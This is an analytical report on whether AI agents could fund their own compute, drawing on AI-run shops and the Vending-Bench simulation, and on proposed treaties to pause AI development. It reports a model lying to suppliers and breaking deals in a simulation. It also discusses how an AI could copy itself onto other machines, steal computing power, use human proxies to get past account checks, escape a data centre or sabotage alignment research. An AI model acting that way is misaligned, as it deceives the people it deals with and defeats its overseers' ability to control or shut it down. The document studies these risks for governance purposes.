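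H100 rents have been rising despite the chip's age. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, and that chips available without a long contract had sold out. A worked example in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* uses a price of $3.93 for March 2025. AWS was charging $5.19 in most of its American regions by August 2026, and $5.97 by October. An AI that earns the money for its own computing has to bid against companies with billions of dollars from investors. A funding crash would probably lower rents, so an AI that already had paying customers might survive more easily after one.

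### What AI systems have earned so far

The best-known trial began in 2025 in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses, put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop for about a month. The agent, which they named Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message customers. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which included an order to generate profits and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

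Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual items that employees asked for. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that it lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their price. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire Claudius", which had made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully.

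The second phase went much better, and the business became profitable. Anthropic used newer models, gave the agent customer-tracking software, and added machines in San Francisco, New York and London. But the agent still made legal errors and people could still manipulate it, and Anthropic described the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" as wide. Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that when Anthropic and Andon Labs tried a similar machine in the newsroom of The Wall Street Journal, people there quickly manipulated the agent. Office workers who enjoy tricking a machine are unusual customers, but an AI with real savings would attract people with stronger motives to manipulate it.

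Andon Labs then moved on to whole shops and cafés. In *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Lichtenberg (2026) calls this change one of the more striking demonstrations of autonomous AI. The first shop, Andon Market, opened in San Francisco in April 2026. An agent called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired people to greet customers and restock the shelves.

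The shop run by the AI agent Luna started badly. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes empty front windows, no sign outside, no price tags and far too many candles. Luna also got employees' schedules wrong and placed large orders the shop didn't need. Early sales were only about $2,000. At an assumed $20 an hour, two full-time workers would cost $1,600 a week, before rent and stock. Luna predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought that unlikely. One of them, Axel Backlund, said the agent could do each task in running a shop but might lack the strategy to make a profit.

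An agent called Mona had similar problems running a café in Stockholm. Willison (2026) reports in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, and later bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, puts the café's sales at 44,000 kronor, or roughly $5,000. Before subtracting the café's expenses, that would rent the 16 chips for about five days.

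### What the best simulated business would pay for

Testing an AI agent in a real shop is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench. In the current version, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* says this version added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days of payments, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

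Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a July 2026 test in which three models ran competing simulated vending machines, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). If it also started with $500, its profit would rent one H100 for 162 days, or the 16 chips for ten days. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy in the simulation could make about $63,000 a year, enough to rent the 16 chips for two months.

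An AI could spend less by paying per token for a model that someone else hosts, since the host can serve many customers on the same chips. A run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 60 to 100 million output tokens. The agent's instructions set a made-up price of $100 per million, so the year's output would cost $6,000 to $10,000. Unless the final balance already includes this charge, it would take more than half of Opus 5's profit, and perhaps nearly all of it.

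Some of that profit would also be hard to repeat outside a simulation. According to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors and lied to suppliers. GPT-5.6 Sol had proposed a minimum price and then quickly undercut it. A real supplier that caught a customer lying could stop selling to it, and price-fixing is illegal in most rich countries.

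Running vending machines doesn't show the most an AI could earn, however, because even a perfect operator can sell only a limited number of snacks. Software work pays much better. The 16 chips cost $44 an hour, less than many freelance programmers charge, and an AI running on them could work on several jobs at once. If it found steady customers, it could plausibly pay to keep running and occasionally fine-tune itself.

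An AI that started with Opus 5's simulated profit, doubled it every year and saved all of it would need about 14 years to afford a 10^26 FLOP training run for a successor at the October price. If it instead made $1 million in profit from software work in the first year and doubled that annually, it would need between seven and eight years, and by then the model it trained would probably be far behind the frontier. Better training methods would lower the cost, but competitors could use most of them too.

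Competition would also make such growth hard. If the AI runs on an open-weight model, anyone else can rent chips and offer the same work, so the price will tend to fall towards the cost of running the model, which would leave little money for training. To earn a large surplus, the AI would need an advantage that others could not easily copy, such as a private improvement to its weights or loyal customers.

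### What it would still need from people

Even an AI system with enough money could not rent a data centre in its own name, because no country treats AI systems as legal persons. For the same reason, it could not own a company or hold a bank account. Luna posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two workers, but Andon Labs formally employs them, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026). On its earlier office machines, Andon Labs charged the agents a fee when its staff restocked shelves or helped with orders, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents made the business decisions, and people did all the physical work and everything that required a legal identity.

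Cloud companies have similar requirements. Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* says that customers must keep a valid credit card on file, that new customers go through an account review, and that some chips require a contract. An AI could get around these checks by finding a person to act for it, knowingly or not. It would then depend on that person, who could keep the money or close the account.

The company that operates the chips can also switch them off. AWS automatically begins shutting down a customer's machines 30 minutes before a block of reserved time ends, and terminates any still running. An AI that missed one payment could therefore lose everything it had not saved elsewhere. Operators can close accounts for breaking their rules, and a court or government can order them to close an account.

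An AI would be harder to switch off if it could copy itself to other operators' machines. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured some of the skills this would take. On simplified tasks in controlled conditions, success rates rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute cautions that a real attempt would require completing several such tasks in a row without being noticed, which its research suggested models could not yet do. A model with a 60% chance of completing each task would complete five in a row only 8% of the time. But these results are a year old, and models have since become much better at long tasks, so these limits may be less reassuring now.

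An AI system would not solve its money problem by copying itself. Each copy of the terabyte-sized model needs its own 16 chips, so ten copies would cost $3.8 million a year and would have to find ten times as much paid work as one.

An AI that could not earn enough might steal computing power instead. The July 2026 incidents showed that models can break into other organisations' systems, though those models did not have to fund their own computing. Theft might keep a copy running for a while, but it is a poor way to train a successor, because the owner of 29,000 chips would almost certainly notice someone else using them for a hundred days.

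### An AI inside a company

The same model can bring in far more money when a company sells its work. Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to about $185 million a day, nearly enough to rent the chips for one training run of 10^26 FLOP. The $10 billion it spent on compute that quarter would have paid for about 50 such runs. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay to use Claude, so in that sense an AI system already earns the money for its own computing and that of its successors.

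Anthropic can earn much more than an AI acting alone partly because it keeps its best models closed, so competitors can't rent chips and sell the same thing. It also has a sales force and contracts with cloud companies, and customers can sue it if something goes wrong. Investors paid for much of this before the revenue arrived, and an AI starting with $500 would not have that advantage.

People at the company still decide how much revenue to spend on training, if any. They could lose some of that control even if no AI left the company. If managers let AI systems choose the experiments, negotiate for chips and set the research budget, those systems would have the legal identity, bank accounts and human staff that Luna had to borrow from Andon Labs. Directors and shareholders could still overrule the systems, but they would have little financial reason to while the company was making money.

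## A proposed treaty to halt development: the MIRI agreement

Companies whose AI systems earn money have little reason to stop improving them, so governments would probably have to impose any lasting halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty for such a halt, with fifteen articles and the reasons for each. Scher and colleagues think companies are likely to build superintelligence before anyone solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They also think even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt.

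The halt would last until alignment researchers had done years of successful work, which could take decades. Another proposal, Plan A, would pause development only from 2035 to 2040. Scher and colleagues admit that in 2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign.

### What the treaty would ban and allow

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would handle the details. It could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

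The draft regulates training runs according to their size. Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and give supervised access to its data, then get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors would allow only methods on an approved list, partly because an unfamiliar method would be a sign of banned research. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23 FLOP, because many of them are already powerful.

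The technical body could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars, medicine and safety testing, even above the main limit. People could also keep using existing models such as those behind ChatGPT.

Inspectors can't enforce limits on training unless they know where the chips are. Owners would therefore have to keep every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Assuming 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, MIRI calculates that 16 chips would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach 10^24 in under three hours, so inspectors would start with the largest sites.

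Large data centres could stay where they were, and owners of smaller clusters would still own their chips but use them remotely. The timetable needs revision, because one article of the treaty gives countries 120 days to bring in every cluster above the limit, while an appendix allows two years for the smallest.

The 16-chip limit would still allow ordinary use. By the previous section's estimate, 16 H100s are enough to run the largest open-weight models, so a small business could run one on its own machines without inspection.

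The treaty would also cover new chips. Monitors would follow each one from the factory to a declared facility, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could cap yearly production so that no country built up enough chips to race ahead after leaving the treaty. Members could sell chips to one another fairly freely, but sales of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent, since a factory can supply chips for many years. China would not accept Taiwan as a signatory state, so MIRI suggests copying the nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan allows international inspections without belonging to the nuclear treaty.

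Finally, the draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and designing or making better AI chips. These restrictions are meant to stop better methods from making the compute limit less effective. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities.

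### How much present practice would become illegal

The table compares some well-known training runs with the limits. The figures come from Scher and colleagues, Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), and estimates in earlier sections.

| Training run | Approximate FLOP | Status of a similar run under the compute limits |
|---|---|---|
| First Transformer experiments | 4 × 10^19 | Free |
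| GPT-2 | 2 × 10^21 | Free |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | Banned |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | Banned |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10^24 | Banned |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | Banned |
| GPT-5 | 7 × 10^25 | Banned |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The ban would cover all frontier training and a good deal of work by smaller companies. For example, Mistral's Large 4 is well behind the frontier, but training it took about twenty times the limit, by the estimate given earlier.

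Light fine-tuning would be almost unaffected. The example in the previous section took 3 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the level at which monitoring starts. The heavier example took 10^24 FLOP, which would be ten times the limit for existing models.

The first row helps explain why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as compute. The training limits alone would have let the Transformer's inventors work without approval, but the research rules would presumably ban a similar project today.

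The draft deals less well with research done by existing models. Its inspectors would mainly check that nobody was training a new model, which is easier than checking how people use existing ones. Scher and colleagues accepted this because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has changed, so inspectors under a treaty signed now would probably have to monitor the use of existing models too. MIRI expects such monitoring to be more invasive, and possibly unworkable if capabilities advance far enough.

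### Why other proposals set higher limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four give numerical limits: MIRI's draft, Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The last column of the table converts processing speeds to numbers of H100s, counting each H100 as 10^15 FLOP per second.

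| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Clusters regulated above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s |

The compute limit in the strictest ban is a thousandth of the limit in the loosest. Much of the difference depends on whether a ban aims to stop development near its present level or to license it up to a ceiling. A licensed company could train a model with about fourteen times as much compute as GPT-5 under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, but could not train GPT-5 again under MIRI's limit.

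MIRI also leaves a large margin for better training methods. It expects some progress before a treaty takes effect, and perhaps some afterwards despite the ban on research. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after a little over six years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would match what 10^27 FLOP can do today. If they became ten times as efficient each year, this would take three years.

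However, a low limit is much harder to enforce, because many more organisations could break it. A hundred-day training run of 10^27 FLOP needs 290,000 H100s, while one of 10^24 FLOP needs only 290. Under ordinary regulation, by contrast, Belfield expects the threshold for government scrutiny, commonly 10^26 FLOP, to rise over time so that it continues to affect only the largest models.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They choose a low limit because they think one set too high could be fatal, while one set too low would mainly deprive the world of some useful AI. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could reasonably prefer a limit of 10^27, or no ban at all.

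### How countries would check on each other

Verification methods range from ordinary inspections to chips that report their own activity. The table draws mainly on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

| Method | What it checks | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Whether declared chips stay in place | Possible now, with access |
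| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Almost any activity, including research | Possible now |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Works well above about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Tracking chips from the factory | Where new chips go | Feasible, but countries would have to set it up |
| Slower connections between groups of chips | That they run models but cannot train large ones efficiently | Small changes to existing technology |
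| Repeating part of a declared computation | Whether the owner described it accurately | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Secure processors attached to chips | What the chips are doing, without exposing sensitive data | One version could take under two years to develop and test |

Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they examined would take years to develop. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on security features built into chips, and expected the best versions to take another two to five years. An early treaty would therefore rely heavily on inspectors in data centres. If they could not confirm what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

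Koopmanschap and Barten think this fallback makes monitoring declared chips feasible. They are also fairly confident that new chips can be tracked, because so few companies make the parts. Finding existing chips that nobody has declared is the least certain task, and it gets harder as the limit falls. MIRI calculates that 10,000 H100s, about the smallest group that satellites reliably detect, could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day. Governments would have to find smaller clusters through sales records, inspections and informants.

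### The cost of banning research

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think their plan would fail without it. They assume that methods improve threefold a year and worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone was equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

Whether a research ban is needed depends on how quickly methods would improve if large training runs stopped. The small experiments discussed earlier showed slow gains, which suggests that a compute limit alone might be enough for years. But those experiments covered only pre-training, and AI systems may now speed up research. MIRI's case for a ban is strongest if capable AI systems are already doing much of that research.

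A ban would be easier to check if only a few people could do the banned work. MIRI estimates that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that perhaps only hundreds are essential to frontier development. Governments could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and roughly a million work for the most relevant hardware companies. Scher and colleagues accept that small projects using ordinary computers would be especially hard to check.

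MIRI hopes the ban would do little harm outside AI. That seems optimistic, since scientists in many fields use general-purpose models and would benefit from better ones. Stopping the design of more efficient AI chips would also keep electricity costs higher for permitted uses.

American law has a precedent for secrecy. Since 1946, it has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. Scientists have also accepted limits voluntarily. In 1975, those at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed not to perform certain dangerous experiments with DNA. MIRI suggests restricting publication and funding first, since they would be easier to control than what researchers try in private.

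### Inspection and military secrets

Countries might refuse inspections even if they wanted a halt. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) argues that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the country being monitored, and that often no arrangement does both. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control* explains that information that proves compliance can also expose other military capabilities or potential targets.

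President Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal of 1955 would have let the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's territory from the air. According to War on the Rocks, Soviet security depended partly on hiding the country's weakness, so the flights would have given the Americans a great advantage.

Counting chips would reveal relatively little beyond a country's total computing power, but checking what the chips compute could reveal weapons research or intelligence work. The MIRI agreement would allow sensitive sites to rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access, and inspectors could not take data away. These rules would make inspections easier to accept but would give a rival less assurance about the sites it was most worried about.

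A more basic flaw in the draft is that the United States or China could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council had agreed unanimously. The other country would still have its intelligence services, and a veto would make it suspicious but would not prove a violation. The council could fix this by removing a member's vote on inspections of its own sites.

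### Enforcement and concentrated power

Members would face the same enforcement measures as outsiders, up to the destruction of hardware. As a last resort, a member with credible evidence that another country was trying to build superintelligence could attack before the council reviewed the evidence. The other members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. The attacker would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the danger had passed.

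The obvious objection is that this could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that countries would defend themselves with or without such a clause, and that stating the consequences openly makes violations less likely. As precedents, they cite sabotage and air strikes against Iran's nuclear facilities, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so these cases offer little evidence of what would happen if the United States attacked a data centre in China, or China attacked one in the United States.

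The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, has the opposite worry. It argues that the US government often avoids confronting countries that break arms-control agreements in order to preserve the agreements. Both concerns are reasonable. A threat to bomb a nuclear power might be too dangerous to carry out, and if that power knew this, the threat would not deter it.

The treaty would also give the United States and China a great deal of power over other countries. Any amendment the two agreed on would take effect for all members. Other governments could make recommendations and might eventually join the council, but would have no right to a seat. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

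MIRI argues that continuing without a treaty would concentrate power even more, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. It also suggests safeguards such as shared oversight and narrow legal powers. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to a government that doubts the danger and sees two rivals gaining a veto over its computing industry. MIRI's own researchers seem to recognise the risk. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the danger of lasting authoritarian rule under a halt as medium and the halt's other main dangers as low.

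### Restraint through threats of sabotage

Countries might also slow each other down without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each power would know that its rivals could sabotage any AI project that threatened them, so it would have less reason to start one. The paper presents this as an analysis of a situation that may soon exist, not a call for attacks.

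Barnett and Scher say the threats could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. They rate the risk of war as high under this arrangement and low under an agreed halt. MIRI is judging its own preferred plan here, which also includes military force as a last resort. But under a treaty, countries would at least know where the limit was and have ways to settle a dispute before anyone attacked.

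Sabotage also works as a deterrent only if rivals can see what a project is doing and reach it. Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a partial precedent, since it limited missile defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable. A similar treaty for AI might require companies to leave their data centres exposed to foreign governments, which would be hard to accept after the security incidents of 2026.

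Even if the threats worked, AI development would probably continue below the level that would provoke an attack. Companies could keep improving commercial products, and governments would have to guess how much improvement their rivals would tolerate.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it breaks

MIRI's draft is modeled mainly on nuclear treaties, and the comparison works well for controlling supplies. Belfield notes that each of the civilian goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body that restricts nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, so governments would have fewer companies to monitor.

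The basic bargain is also similar. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and can use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Belfield proposes an AI equivalent in which countries would have to meet international safety rules before importing advanced chips. His plan would regulate frontier training and might eventually move it into a project led by the United States and its allies, so this kind of bargain could support continued development as well as a halt.

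Countries have also agreed to limits below the number of weapons they already had. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads each. Large-scale inspection is possible too, since the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences credits past agreements between Washington and Moscow with reducing the risk of nuclear conflict, but says such agreements take time, leadership and compromise. A change of leadership might help, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, which summarises a 2026 book on how domestic upheaval can make arms control possible.

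AI chips are harder to regulate than uranium because they have so many ordinary uses. Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that countries want to limit military technology without giving up its civilian benefits. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is suitable for a reactor or a bomb, but an AI chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a banned model. Falling compute requirements could also make smaller groups of chips dangerous.

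Deterrence also works differently for AI than for nuclear weapons. The threat of nuclear retaliation discourages countries from using their weapons, but it did not stop the United States or the Soviet Union from building them. Threats of sabotage would have to stop a rival from building a powerful AI system at all, which is closer to the long effort to prevent Iran from obtaining a bomb.

A treaty against superintelligence would also need a much better record than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the NPT, and North Korea joined, withdrew and then tested a nuclear weapon. The NPT can still be worthwhile if it keeps the number of nuclear states low. But MIRI considers a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large nuclear war, so by its own standard the treaty would fail if anyone built even one.

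## A proposed pause from 2035 to 2040: Plan A

Plan A would let AI development continue under supervision, pause it only once AI matched the best human experts, and keep building chips throughout. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would stop frontier development as soon as countries signed it and would limit the supply of chips. The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026 as a scenario, a year-by-year story in which the United States makes every decision the way the group thinks it should. Other countries act as the group expects them to, which includes cheating when that benefits them. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040, ten years later than it would have without a deal.

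### From a deal in 2029 to a restart in 2040

In the scenario, a series of alarming AI models convinces the US government that it has lost control of the situation. It won't slow American companies while China races, so it proposes joint rules to China. The table follows Gan's summary and Scott Alexander's in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Alexander wrote a small part of the scenario.

| Period | What happens |
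|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, and start counting each other's chips |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models in audited data centres, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together |
| 2035 | Both countries pause at the level of top human experts |
| 2035 to 2040 | Millions or billions of expert-level AIs work on alignment and other problems |
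| 2040 | Development restarts, if the alignment work has succeeded |

The restart date is flexible. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue indefinitely.

Plan A calls this a slowdown only by comparison with what its authors expect otherwise. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the economy would roughly double every year and only 8% of Americans would have jobs by 2036 or 2037. Anyone who doubts those forecasts will also doubt that the world needs such a drastic agreement.

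### How each side would check on the other

The two governments would first take joint control of new chips. They would then trace existing chips through sales records and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side could audit. Plan A estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. Developing the monitoring equipment would take a year or two.

They expect verification to be cheap because about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that owners can declare. The first equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The same percentage of all AI capital spending this year would be between $1 billion and $10 billion.

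Plan A assumes that China would hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and use them to build the most dangerous AI it could. It estimates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Under Gan's square-root rule, a hidden project with 1.5% of the leader's compute would do research at about 12% of the leader's speed, so work that took the leader 18 months would take it about 12 years. A hidden project could also try linking ordinary devices, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports Plan A's estimate that one frontier model would require 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which is too many to use in secret.

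Companies would have to publish how they design and train their models, though customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo thinks open research would speed up safety work and expose dangerous practices. It would also let other companies and countries catch up, which he wants because he fears what a single company or president could do with a large lead.

In case the agreement collapses, the plan would have America build its new data centres in Mongolia and China build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, adds that each country's chips would need regular encrypted messages from the other to keep running. If one side cheated, both would lose the computing power they had built since the deal, and any new race would start roughly where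 the old one had stopped. This arrangement is called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

They put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does happen. He supports the plan because he thinks that the alternatives are worse and that AIs would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions.

### Why the plan pauses late and keeps building chips

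An early halt has to last a long time, and Alexander doubts that it would. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before they lapsed, but the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A long halt would also give hidden projects more time, and chips and methods would keep improving until a university could train a dangerous system. He adds that waiting has its own risks, because AI might help prevent other disasters, such as engineered pandemics.

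Pausing at expert level would also provide AIs to work on the alignment problem. Kokotajlo thinks that a decade of research by humans alone probably wouldn't solve it, but that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might do so in a few years. Because the AIs might not be trustworthy at first, guards would search people leaving the data centres, network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and AIs from rival companies would watch for suspicious behaviour.

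Plan A calls for building more chips so that capability comes from larger models instead of cleverer methods. Davidson agrees that this is probably safer, since developers can build large models that reason in readable text, while more efficient ones might reason in a form that people can't follow. Better methods are also more likely than chips to leak to a hidden project.

Plan A depends on expert-level AI being safe enough to use. If such a system could escape from its data centre or secretly sabotage the alignment research, pausing in 2035 would be too late, and MIRI's early halt would be the better plan.

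### How long two rivals would keep a pause

Gan uses Plan A as his main example of an agreement that must survive attempts to cheat. In the second half of his paper, he models two countries that each either pause or secretly advance. His illustrative payoffs are the same for both countries.

| What happens | Payoff to a country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and its rival fails to respond in time | 3.2 |
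| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

These payoffs combine the value of surviving, the value of controlling advanced AI and the cost of development. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each would do even better by cheating on the pause, so without inspections they race.

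Suppose inspectors have a chance p of catching a cheat in time. If they did, the rival would restart its own programme, leaving the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. On average, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p, which equals the 2.5 from an honest pause when p is about 32%.

"In time" means before the follower, which starts six months behind, catches up with the paused leader. At the start of the pause it would need 12 months. But both countries keep adding chips while their models stand still, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner. Inspectors then have less time to reach the same 32%. If w is the number of months they have, they must find cheating at a monthly rate of at least

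m = 0.383 ÷ w

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 ÷ 1.5. Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 × m.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Detection rate needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. This preference begins at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, even though the leader's visible lead has not changed.

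Gan then varies the terms and the circumstances.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Follower does as much verified safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| A country needs two months to restart after catching a cheat | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
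| The rivals are equal, and 12 months of secret progress is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and six months is decisive | Never holds |

Matched safety research makes the joint pause safer and therefore more valuable, so the countries have more to lose by cheating and more reason to pay for inspections.

Gan's example uses a 36-month pause, and 31.8 months is the point where the game ends, because after that the leader's scheduled restart would come before the follower could catch up. For a 60-month pause like Plan A's, his equations imply that halving the cost of monitoring would make the pause hold until about month 37, and that the cost would have to fall to about a sixth of the original for the pause to last the full five years.

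Even when the pause holds in Gan's sense, it is not very secure. A 32% chance of being caught makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that 68% to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost more than three times what either country gains from cooperating.

The dates also depend heavily on made-up payoffs. When Gan uses the risks from his own simulation, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, the pause holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater go ahead than restart, so threatening to restart doesn't deter cheating. Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as decisive, although in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first.

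### Whether Plan A could last five years

Slower chip production would help Plan A more than any of the changes in Gan's table. In his example, compute doubles every six months and so grows about ninefold by month 18.9. According to figures that Davidson quotes, Plan A's compute would grow fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033 but only 26 to 100% a year from 2034. At the later rates, ninefold growth would take between three and nine and a half years, so a follower like Gan's might stay deterred for the whole pause.

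But Plan A would not leave China in that position. Open research is meant to let others catch up, and the United States' share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Plan A is therefore closer to the case of equal rivals than to the main example. If 12 months of secret progress is decisive, Gan's formula with the slower chip growth gives a pause of about two to five years.

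The chips built before the pause are a bigger problem. By 2033, Plan A would have increased the world's compute about a hundredfold. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so a year-long explosion would take two weeks instead. Under Gan's square-root rule, it would take about five weeks. Both are far below the 6.9 months his example requires, and at the monitoring cost he assumes, the pause could never begin.

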